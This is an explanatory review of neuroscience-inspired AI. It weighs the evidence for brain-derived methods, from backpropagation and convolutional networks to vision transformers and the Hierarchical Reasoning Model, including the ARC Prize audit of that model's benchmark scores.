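# Neuroscience-inspired approaches to artificial intelligence and what they have achieved in learning, generalisation, robustness and interpretability

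## What it means to borrow from the brain, and how to tell whether it helped

Neuroscience-inspired artificial intelligence, or NeuroAI, is the practice of basing the design of machine-learning systems on findings about brains. It is as old as AI itself. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a simple logical device, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt used a similar model neuron to create a machine that learned to recognise patterns. Since then engineers have drawn on the layered wiring of the visual cortex, the way connections between neurons strengthen with use, and the replay of memories during sleep. Many researchers expect that further ideas from the brain will lead to systems that learn from less data, cope better with unfamiliar situations, or are safer.

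### How an artificial network learns

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. In symbols, y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights represent synapses, the connections between real neurons. A layer is a row of artificial neurons that receive the same inputs, and a deep network is a stack of layers, each taking the outputs of the one below. The computer scientist Shimon Ullman describes this as a "highly reductionist" model of cortical circuitry.

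Training means finding good weights. The hard part is credit assignment: working out which connections, out of possibly billions, are responsible for an error. The standard method is backpropagation, which goes like this:

1. Feed an example through the layers and record the activity of every neuron.
2. Compare the output with the right answer and express the error as a single number.
3. Work out how much a small change in each output neuron would change that number. This is the neuron's share of the blame.
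4. Pass the blame back a layer at a time. A neuron inherits blame from every neuron it feeds, in proportion to the weight of the connection between them.
5. Shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then start again with new examples.

The smallest possible case is a chain of two weights with no bias and no nonlinearity. The input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, so the output is 6, which is 1 higher than the right answer of 5. If the error is half the squared difference, the correction for the second weight is proportional to the overshoot times the activity reaching that weight, 1 × 2 = 2. The correction for the first weight is proportional to the overshoot times the second weight times the input, 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to about 5.87.

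### Why the brain probably does not learn this way

The problem is that correcting the first weight requires the 3, which is the value of the second weight and belongs to a different connection. A real synapse has access to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and perhaps to a chemical signal that reaches many synapses at once, but, as far as anyone knows, not to the strength of a synapse further along.

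Nerve impulses normally run one way along a fibre, and the chemical signals that travel backwards are slower by orders of magnitude. To send errors back, the brain would therefore need a second set of connections whose strengths keep matching the forward ones as learning changes them. Researchers call this the weight transport problem, and *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* describes copying the strengths in this way as "likely impossible biologically".

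Timing is also a problem. In backpropagation, the network runs forward, stores its activities while the error signal travels back, and only then changes its weights, whereas the cortex runs continuously. The cortex has many feedback connections, but unlike the error signals in backpropagation, the signals they carry from higher areas change the activity of the neurons they reach.

Backpropagation made deep learning work, but it is also one of its least brain-like parts. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, in *Backpropagation and the brain*, acknowledge that the algorithm has a history of looking biologically problematic, but they report renewed interest in whether it can help explain learning in the cortex. Local alternatives are more biologically plausible but have so far not matched its performance on harder tasks. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms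 and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues found that many of them did well on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, but the main families they tried did significantly worse than backpropagation on the image sets CIFAR and ImageNet.

### What there is to borrow

Whether an engineer should care how the brain works depends on what the engineer wants from it. In 1976 the neuroscientist David Marr and Tomaso Poggio separated three levels of explanation for a system that processes information: the goal it serves (the computational level), the procedure it follows (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). A cash register's goal is addition. Its procedure might be to add digits in columns and carry, and its parts might be gears or transistors. Two registers can share this goal but use different procedures and parts.

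Engineers can borrow at any of these levels. An engineer who trains a network to predict its next input, because brains seem to do so, borrows a goal. Storing past experiences and replaying them during training borrows a procedure, and building a chip whose circuits stay idle until an electrical spike arrives borrows the hardware. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a manifesto from the AI company DeepMind, favours borrowing goals and procedures and considers the hardware less relevant. It treats biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement". On that view, arguments that the brain does not use backpropagation are no reason to stop using it in machines.

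Even when the levels are distinguished, the term "brain-inspired" remains ambiguous. Bavaresco (2026), in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, points out that naming a brain region barely helps. A model "inspired by V1", the first cortical area to process visual input, might imitate how single neurons respond, how whole populations respond, how the area connects to others, or what an animal can no longer do when the area is damaged.

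Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, argues that researchers can't infer computational principles from recordings of neurons alone, because they have to know what kind of structure to look for, and that knowledge has mostly come from outside biology. For example, neuroscience took its models of efficient coding from information theory and its models of how the visual system handles fine and coarse detail from Fourier analysis. If he is right, much of what AI seems to borrow from the brain originally came from engineering.

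### Inspiration, resemblance and benefit

Someone who says that an AI method "comes from the brain" may be making any of these claims:

- **Inspiration.** Findings about the brain led the inventors to the method. The evidence is historical: papers, citations, careers, what people knew and when.
- **Resemblance.** The method works in some respect as the brain does. The evidence is a comparison with neural recordings, anatomy or behaviour.
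- **Benefit.** The method performs better because of the part that resembles the brain. The evidence can only be an experiment.

Computing systems often draw inspiration from the brain, or work well, without closely resembling it. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* recounts that when John von Neumann outlined the modern digital computer in 1945, the only work he cited was McCulloch and Pitts's paper on neurons. That is inspiration of a sort, but few people would conclude that a laptop resembles a brain. The same essay describes transformers, the networks behind today's language models, as notably unlike the brain, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time. Their central operation, attention, lets each piece of a text draw on the other pieces most relevant to it. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a workshop at the US National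 Science Foundation, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) liken attention to the way context modulates responses in the cortex, but concede that the likeness is rather abstract. They also list the splitting of input into tokens, the dense matrix multiplications and the scarcity of feedback as mismatches.

A harder case is temporal-difference learning, a core method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The system keeps an estimate V of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After every step it computes a prediction error,

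δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward it has just received and γ, a number slightly below one, discounts reward that lies further off. It then moves V(now) a little way towards closing the gap. Because the estimate for the next situation counts as evidence, value can spread backwards from one cue to an earlier one. Animals show something similar. A dog that has learned to expect food after a bell will come to respond to a light that precedes the bell, even if the light never came with food.

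Hassabis and colleagues cite this effect, second-order conditioning, as evidence that the method was "inextricably intertwined" with research on animal behaviour. Gershman disputes this based on the publication dates. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who invented the method, published a major paper on conditioning in 1981 and a chapter on it in 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter includes the algorithm. Gershman reasons that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. The difference by 1990 was that Sutton and Barto had slowly clarified the engineering problem. The well-known finding that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward came after both publications.

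This matters because temporal-difference learning is often cited as an example of the brain's influence on AI. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a position paper from the same workshop, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) list it among advances that they say were each extracted from "a specific neuroscience finding". Yet they also write that Sutton and Barto formalised the signal "independently" of the dopamine work. The resemblance is striking, but the inspiration was looser and came from animal behaviour rather than from neurons.

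Discovering that an algorithm resembles the brain can be useful even after the algorithm has been built. Hassabis and colleagues treat the resemblance as validation, because if the brain also uses an algorithm, engineers have a reason to persist with it even when it underperforms. Gershman makes the weaker claim that such convergence is a useful hint, but neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. He also warns against reducing the brain to a single score that everyone then optimises.

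### The dispute of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, The Transmitter published *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, a citation analysis of the two fields by Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra. He found that the connection between them is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Most of what neuroscience borrows from AI is tools, and much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte wrote that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

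Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page disagreed. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI, and proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. This argument has some merit. Geoffrey Hinton took a degree in experimental psychology before he turned to AI, and reference lists don't record what he brought with him. Hassabis and colleagues had already remarked that AI researchers sometimes draw on neuroscience without acknowledging it. But citations can also overstate the influence, since a paper may cite a famous study of the visual cortex without drawing on it.

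The other commentary stresses that the absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is rising, and that many design choices in current AI parallel purported properties of the brain. But the number can rise while its share of a fast-growing literature shrinks, and a parallel isn't evidence that a design was borrowed from the brain. An interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, was published on 27 October. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) says that the two fields have diverged, that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still offer AI new insights in the long term.

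Even if Duarte is right, old concepts could still be essential to modern systems. And even if his critics are right, AI could have drawn heavily on the brain in the past and have nothing more to gain from it. Citation counts and biographies are evidence about what inspired a system, but they cannot settle whether its brain-like part is what makes it good.

### The argument from concentration

Zador and colleagues conclude from their history that somebody should now be developing alternatives to the dominant AI design, whether that design stalls in three years or in fifteen. Industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and they say nearly all of it goes to this one design: transformers trained on huge fixed datasets with dense computation on graphics chips. They concede that scaling it up may well bring further gains, but they think scale alone is unlikely to provide skill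 in the physical world, the ability to keep learning after deployment, or efficient use of energy and data. They argue that past major advances in architecture came from academic research, mostly informed by neuroscience, and never from enlarging existing designs.

The history is shakier than the paper suggests. Attention had academic precursors, but the transformer itself came out of Google in 2017. The paper's energy comparison also needs care, because it sets the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a frontier model, an amount of energy, against the brain's 20 watts, a rate of use. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, so the gap is still about 14,000-fold. That figure leaves out evolution, which the paper describes as a vast prior course of training, and the fact that one trained model can serve millions of people. Gershman once suggested that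 a new institute at Harvard limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb if it really wanted brain-inspired AI, but the institute did not adopt the suggestion.

Putting nearly all funding into one design is still risky, whoever invented it. That is a reason to fund alternatives in general, but to favour brain-derived ones, a funder needs evidence that brain-derived parts improve results.

### Testing for benefit

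Such evidence is hard to get. If a laboratory adds a brain-derived module to a network and the error rate falls from 10 to 8 per cent, the cause could be the module's design, the extra weights it added, or the months the team spent tuning the new system. Bavaresco observes that debugging, tuning and small architectural choices matter so much that it is usually very hard to tell whether the brain idea or an implementation detail caused the improvement. She adds that the public mostly hears about the successes, while many equally brain-inspired ideas never leave the laboratory.

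To test whether a brain-inspired feature helped, researchers can compare the system with a matched baseline, which has the same data, size and compute and lacks only that feature. They should tune the baseline just as hard. They can also run an ablation, which removes one component of a system to measure what it contributed. When only one thing has changed, the two amount to the same experiment. But brain-inspired systems usually change several things at once, so researchers have to remove the components one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Ideally, they replace each one with an ordinary module of equal size. If the error stays the same, the gain came from the extra capacity and had little to do with biology.

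It is also easy to forget to check whether the part that helped came from biology. Convolutional networks are the classic borrowing from the visual cortex, but Gershman shows that much of their efficiency comes from an assumption that contradicts the recordings that inspired the networks.

"Better" also needs pinning down, because a gain of one kind need not bring another:

- **Learning efficiency** is how much data or computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. The electricity that a chip draws is a separate matter.
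- **Generalisation** is performance on inputs the system has not seen. The demanding version, out-of-distribution generalisation, uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data.
- **Robustness** is how well performance holds up when something damages the input, whether by accident, as with blur or noise, or on purpose, as with adversarial examples, which an attacker alters slightly to make a model fail.
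- **Interpretability** is how far a person can work out what the network's internal activity represents and how it produces the output.

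## Layered visual cortex and convolutional networks

Researchers have analysed convolutional networks more carefully than most other brain-inspired methods. Each neuron in a convolutional network receives input from a small part of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. Layers that detect features alternate with layers that discard some detail about where those features were. Engineers based some of this design on the visual cortex and added the rest themselves.

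### From the cat's cortex to the neocognitron

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while moving patterns of light across the animals' field of view. Each neuron responded only to a small part of that field, called its receptive field. Their 1962 paper, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, distinguished simple cells from complex cells. A simple cell has separate regions that respond to light and to dark. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* explains that adding up the input over those regions is enough to predict how the cell will respond to a new pattern. Most simple cells respond strongly to an edge at one angle in one place. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but it keeps responding when the edge moves within its receptive field.

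Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain this. A simple cell would collect signals from a row of cells in the relay station between the eye and the cortex, so that an edge lying along the row would excite them all. A complex cell would collect signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at neighbouring positions. Further stages would combine these signals into detectors for more complicated shapes.

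*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned the scheme into a working network. Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at Japan's public broadcaster NHK, wanted both to understand the brain and to build better character readers. Most existing readers failed if a character was out of position. The neocognitron's S-cells, modelled on simple cells, detect features through connections that change with learning. Its C-cells, modelled on complex cells, have fixed connections to a patch of S-cells and respond strongly if at least one of them does. Fukushima stacked three such pairs of layers, so that deeper cells respond to larger patterns and are less sensitive to their position.

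Fukushima wrote that the hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", because some complex cells receive signals straight from the relay station. He also assumed, without evidence from the recordings, that all the S-cells that detect one feature at different positions have identical input weights. During learning, the network picks the S-cell that responds most strongly, strengthens its active inputs, and makes the same change to every other S-cell in the group. Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether or how real synapses change together in this way.

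In a simulation, he showed the network the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each and at random positions, without labels. Afterwards each digit activated its own cell in the last layer, even when he shifted it, distorted it or added noise. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only with careful tuning.

### Convolution, weight sharing and pooling

The modern version of an S-layer is a convolution. The network slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The output is 0 over a patch of uniform brightness, because the products cancel, and 3 over a patch where the left column is dark (0) and the rest is bright (1). The grid of outputs, or feature map, therefore shows where the image has a vertical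 edge with its bright side on the right. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to decide in advance to look for edges.

In one dimension, the difference from an ordinary layer comes down to a subscript. If xⱼ is the input at position j and zᵢ the output at position i, a fully connected layer computes

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ,

with a separate weight for every pair of positions. A convolutional layer computes

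zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢ₋ⱼ xⱼ,

where the weight depends only on how far apart i and j are and in which direction, and is zero beyond the edge of the filter.

Local connections and shared weights greatly reduce the number of weights a layer needs. To turn a 32 by 32 grey image into a map of the same size, a fully connected layer needs a weight from each of 1,024 pixels to each of 1,024 outputs, or 1,048,576 weights. A locally connected layer, in which each output has its own weights but is connected only to the 3 by 3 patch around it, needs about 9,216. A convolutional layer, in which all the outputs share one 3 by 3 filter, needs 9. Real layers use many filters to detect many features, but 64 filters of this size have only 576 weights.

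Pooling is the modern version of a C-layer. It divides the feature map into small blocks, often 2 by 2, and keeps only the average or the maximum of each, so a 32 by 32 map shrinks to 16 by 16. Convolution alone leaves a network sensitive to position, because when an object moves by one pixel, the pattern in the feature map moves with it. Max pooling removes the effect of this shift as long as the strongest response stays inside the same block.

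Shared weights reduce the need for data because all 1,024 positions in an image help to train the same nine weights. A fully connected network uses different weights for each position, so if it has been trained on an edge only in the top left corner, it has learned nothing about the same edge in the bottom right.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, proved that convolutional networks need fewer training images than locally or fully connected networks on an artificial task. Each image consists of k patches of d pixels, and a pattern that can appear in any patch determines the label. The number of training images a convolutional network needs grows as k + d, while a locally connected network needs at least on the order of kd and a fully connected one at least on the order of k²d. With 100 patches of 10 pixels, and ignoring constant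 factors, these come to 110, 1,000 and 100,000 images. Photographs fit the assumptions less closely, so the proof explains why convolutional networks should have an advantage but doesn't establish how large it is in practice.

### Backpropagation and scale

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, built a convolutional network at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read handwritten US zip codes. They called its layout "reminiscent of the Neocognitron", but replaced Fukushima's learning rule with backpropagation, which they considered more appropriate for classification. They justified the design purely on engineering grounds. A fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many weights to generalise, and a feature detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere. They took weight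 sharing from a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, and cited no work in physiology.

Even the small receptive fields in convolutional networks have a source besides Hubel and Wiesel's findings. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio trace them to the Perceptron, Rosenblatt's learning machine, which appeared at almost the same time as those findings.

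The zip-code network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. After training on 9,840 digits, it misclassified 3.4 per cent of the test set. Leaving 9 per cent of the handwritten digits unclassified reduced its error rate on the rest to 1 per cent, but the group had set the thresholds for rejecting digits using the test images.

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton applied the same approach on a far larger scale in *ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks*. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its first choice was wrong for 37.5 per cent of the test images, and its top five choices missed the right answer for 17 per cent. Both error rates were considerably lower than those of any earlier system. Some of its layers used max pooling, which is closer to Fukushima's C-cells than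 Le Cun's averaging was. Its neurons turned negative totals into zero, as Fukushima's had, but Krizhevsky and colleagues chose them to make training faster. The other new elements were graphics chips and a huge collection of labelled photographs, neither of which was based on the cortex.

### What locality and weight sharing each contribute

Locality has much better biological support than weight sharing. Bartunov and colleagues call small receptive fields "very biologically realistic", but point out that weight sharing would require many neurons to hold precisely the same values, which has "no empirical support". A synapse has no known access to the strength of distant ones, a problem that backpropagation also faces. An experiment that tests locality and weight sharing separately can therefore distinguish the effect of a brain-like feature from the effect of one that isn't.

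A locally connected network makes this possible because it keeps the small receptive fields but drops weight sharing. Le Cun ran the comparison in 1989 on 480 tiny digit images. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) and *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2021) repeated it with modern networks. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. The networks in each row had the same training data.

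| Experiment | Fully connected | Locally connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Cun, digits | 87.0 | 88.5 | 98.4 |
| Neyshabur, CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| Neyshabur, CIFAR-100 | 36.6 | 58.6 | 63.7 |
| Pogodin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | – | 80.9 | 88.3 |
| Pogodin and colleagues, ImageNet | – | 46.7 | 63.5 |
| Bartunov and colleagues, ImageNet | – | 28.6 | 36.1 |

Le Cun's digit experiment overstates the benefit of weight sharing, because most test digits had shifted copies in the training set. He made the 480 images by shifting 120 drawings to four positions and then split them at random. Neyshabur concludes from his results that most of the benefit of convolution comes from locality rather than weight sharing. But the fully connected network in the table is a weak baseline, because it copies the eight-layer design of a convolutional network. A shallower one, trained ten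 times as long, reached 78.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Against that baseline, the benefit of locality falls from 21 points to about 7, which is still twice the benefit of weight sharing.

Weight sharing matters more when the task is harder. When Pogodin and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and by 17 on ImageNet. Bartunov and colleagues found a drop of 7.5 points on ImageNet, in networks they had designed to suit other learning algorithms.

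There is weaker evidence that the layered hierarchy, which also came from Hubel and Wiesel, improves accuracy. Neyshabur found that, with long enough training, a network with one convolutional layer reached 87.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 89.8 per cent of a network with eight. The shallower network needed 138 million weights, compared with 1.45 million for the deeper one. On small images, depth therefore mainly saves memory and computation, but Krizhevsky and colleagues considered it essential on ImageNet.

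Pogodin and colleagues explored whether a brain could get the benefit of shared weights without copying them. They first showed a locally connected network many shifted versions of each image, much as eye movements might. Sixteen versions raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.9 to 85.0 per cent but made training much slower. They then proposed a sleep-like phase in which lateral connections give groups of neurons the same input, and a local learning rule pulls each neuron's response towards the group's average until the weights nearly match. On ImageNet this raised accuracy from 46.7 to 61.7 per cent when the network "slept" after every 256 images, and to 54.5 per cent when it slept after every 25,600. They concede that sleeping every 256 images is too frequent to be biologically plausible. In these ImageNet runs they also set the weights directly to their averages instead of simulating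 the neural dynamics. Brains could possibly use such a scheme, but there is no evidence yet that any do.

Locality itself can emerge without anyone borrowing it. Neyshabur trained a fully connected network with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and the surviving connections turned out to be local. The network reached 85.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. Nearby pixels are related in almost any photograph, so evolution, an engineer and a training algorithm can all find the same solution. Convolutional networks also learn edge filters much like those of V1 in their first layer, yet Neyshabur notes that replacing that layer with a standard mathematical model of such filters makes performance worse. (Later attempts at V1-like front ends aimed at robustness instead.)

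### Vision transformers and the value of fewer assumptions

If built-in assumptions make up for missing data, they should matter less as the amount of data grows. Researchers tested this with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turn each patch into a list of numbers and pass the lists through attention layers. These layers have no built-in preference for neighbouring patches.

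Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer in 2020. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that it overtook ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, once the pretraining dataset was large enough. With too little data it generalised poorly, which they attributed to its lacking the inductive bias of convolutional networks. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how Touvron and colleagues soon set out to show that transformers did not need such an enormous dataset. Their model learned partly by imitating a trained convolutional network with 84 million weights. This weakens their case, since the model could have picked up convolutional assumptions from that network.

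Even with plentiful data, transformers did not drop every assumption built into convolutional networks. As Pogodin and colleagues point out, they still apply the same weights to every patch, which real neurons probably can't do. Locality, which has good biological support, proved dispensable beyond the patches themselves.

Later vision transformers, such as Swin, brought some locality back. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges patches into progressively coarser layers, much like a convolutional hierarchy. In *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025), the large Swin model scored 86 per cent on ImageNet with 197 million weights, against 82.5 per cent for a plain vision transformer with 304 million. Differences in pretraining could explain part of the gap. In 2022, Liu and colleagues rebuilt a ResNet, which is a convolutional network,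 with a transformer's training recipe and proportions. Their network, ConvNeXt, performed about as well as Swin, which suggests that much of the transformers' lead came from better training and tuning.

Whether convolutional networks or transformers perform better still depends on the data. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared two versions of the RetinaNet object detector on satellite images, one using a convolutional network with 95 million weights and the other a vision transformer with 97 million. On the DOTA dataset, the convolutional version led by 11 points on a standard detection score, but the gap narrowed on the larger xView dataset. This is weak evidence about vision in general, because the datasets differ in more than size and RetinaNet was originally a convolutional design, but it fits the wider literature. According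 to *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025), convolutional networks perform better when data is scarce, and transformers commonly do when it is plentiful. Transformers with extensive pretraining also handle partly hidden objects and unfamiliar kinds of image well.

The two families are also about equally similar to the human visual cortex when their training is matched, according to work by Conwell and colleagues cited in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026).

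### Shape, texture and a disputed test

A network can score well on ordinary photographs while relying on cues that fail on other kinds of images. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people use shape. Such a network might recognise a cat in a photograph by its fur but fail to recognise one in a line drawing.

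Their test used cue-conflict images. With style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another, they made images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then had to name the object. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape about 96 per cent of the time and ResNet-50's about 22 per cent. The researchers then trained the same network on a repainted version of ImageNet, in which texture no longer indicated the category, and its figure rose to about 81 per cent. The architecture could therefore use shape,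 but ordinary training photographs had not required it to.

Larger models have since closed most of the gap. ViT-22B, a Google vision transformer with 22 billion weights, scored 87 per cent in 2023. Imagen, a Google image generator that researchers turned into a classifier, scored 99 per cent.

By then the test itself had come under criticism. Its score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network that gets 10 shapes and 5 textures right in 1,000 images has the same shape bias, 67 per cent, as one that gets 600 and 300. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows images in which the supposed texture cue also contains outlines from the picture that supplied the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) makes a similar criticism and adds that the texture covers much of the image, which strengthens its signal in a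 network that pools local evidence from everywhere. It instead suppresses one kind of feature at a time, measures how much accuracy falls, and concludes that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, such as contours and parts of objects. Reliance on local shape is a more believable weakness in a network made of small filters than a bias towards texture, and it would still leave the network poor at using the outline of a whole object.

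Changing a network's training images may do more about this than changing its architecture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training on images that start out blurred and weak in contrast and colour, like an infant's sight, and gradually become clearer. The researchers trained models with and without this diet on three collections of between 0.28 and 1.5 million images, and report that the models trained with it relied more on shape. Both groups used the same underlying images, so the diet is a good candidate for the cause. But the researchers measured shape bias with cue-conflict images, so the doubts about that test also apply to their result.

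## Reasoning models built on cortical hierarchy and multiple timescales

Convolutional networks borrowed the idea of successive stages that detect ever larger patterns from the visual cortex. Newer models borrow from how the cortex works over time. Lower cortical areas follow the latest input closely, while higher areas combine information over longer periods and send signals back down. In June 2025, Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network based on this pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that HRM, trained on only about 1,000 examples, beat much larger language models.

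### How the model solves a Sudoku

A standard transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Wang and colleagues argue that this gives it too few sequential steps for puzzles that require search. HRM gets more steps by running the same layers repeatedly. It has a fast module and a slow module, each a transformer with four layers, and each keeps a state, which is a list of numbers for every cell of the puzzle. If x is the encoded puzzle, z the fast state and y the slow state, the updates are

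z ← F(z, y, x) at every step,

y ← S(y, z) at the end of every cycle.

A Sudoku goes through HRM like this:

1. The input layer turns the 81 cells, blanks included, into 81 lists of 512 numbers.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the current slow state. The slow module then updates once, using the result.
3. Step 2 happens again, which makes four fast updates and two slow ones.
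4. The output layer reads the slow state and fills in all 81 cells at once.
5. A new round begins from the states that the last one left behind. There are up to 16 rounds.

HRM's first answer to a Sudoku puzzle may put two 7s in the same row. The program has no rule against this, so HRM must learn from solved examples to change one of them in a later round. When Wang and colleagues decoded the intermediate answers, they saw digits appear and disappear in a pattern that resembled guessing and backtracking. In mazes, HRM seemed to start with several routes and then drop the blocked ones. The network stores only eight layers, but sixteen rounds of six updates, each through four layers, add up to 384 layers of computation.

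HRM uses its slow module to keep the computation from stalling. A network that repeats one operation tends to settle, so each further step changes its state less. Each slow update gives the fast module a new context, so its state starts changing again.

Training such a network by ordinary backpropagation requires storing every intermediate state, which takes a lot of memory and which the brain probably doesn't do. HRM sends the error back only through the last update of each module and treats everything earlier as constant. This one-step gradient is a reasonable approximation once the state has stopped changing. For example, a network that repeatedly updates a single number by z ← wz + 1, with w = 0.5, settles at z = 2. The true slope of this final value with respect to w is z/(1 − w) = 4, because w acts at every repetition. Counting only the last repetition gives a slope of 2, which has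 the right sign but is half the true size.

HRM also receives a correction after every round, a technique called deep supervision, which Wang and colleagues link to brain rhythms that regulate when learning happens. Another output is trained to decide when to stop, with a reward of 1 for stopping on a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues compare this mechanism to the brain's switching between quick and deliberate thought. In practice, it mostly saves training time. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More* that HRM averaged fewer than two rounds per Sudoku during training but ran all 16 during testing.

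Wang and colleagues gave a biological justification for nearly every part of HRM, but they noted in a footnote that its two modules are abstractions and don't correspond to particular brain rhythms.

### The scores and the missing baseline

HRM has 27 million weights. Trained on 1,000 puzzles, it solved 55 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus. It also found the shortest path in 74.5 per cent of the 30 by 30 mazes in Maze-Hard. According to the paper's abstract, HRM achieves nearly perfect Sudoku results from 1,000 examples, but the version that did so was trained on 3.8 million.

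HRM attracted attention for its results on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 5 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Leading language models of the time scored zero on the Sudokus and mazes, but they had not trained on those puzzles, so their scores are weak evidence about the architecture. Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same data. It scored zero on both puzzle sets and 21 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. This transformer is a better baseline, but it lacked the repeated rounds and the learned halting as well as the hierarchy, so any of these could have caused the gain.

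### The ARC Prize audit

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM's components separately. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives HRM's scores on hidden tasks as 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second meaningful progress.

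They then replaced the two modules with a plain transformer of about 27 million weights and kept the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and the two performed equally well with only one round. The comparison matched size, data and training procedure, but HRM used more computation and nobody tuned the transformer. Both differences favour HRM, so the 5-point gap probably overestimates what the hierarchy contributes on this benchmark.

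Other parts mattered far more:

- **Repeated rounds.** Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds gained more than 15 points even when the auditors allowed it only one round at test time.
- **Altered copies of the puzzles.** HRM trains on up to 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of each task. The auditors found that 300 were nearly as good, and that 30 came within 4 points of the best score.
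- **Puzzle identifiers.** HRM never sees a task's example pairs side by side. It receives one input grid and a code for the task, and has to learn during training which transformation goes with which code. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training data.

The identifiers change what the ARC score means, because HRM trains on example pairs from the same tasks it is tested on, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those 400 tasks alone, without Wang and colleagues' 560 other tasks, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when they were included. Most of its ability therefore came from storing the rules of particular puzzles in its weights, and little from a general skill at reasoning.

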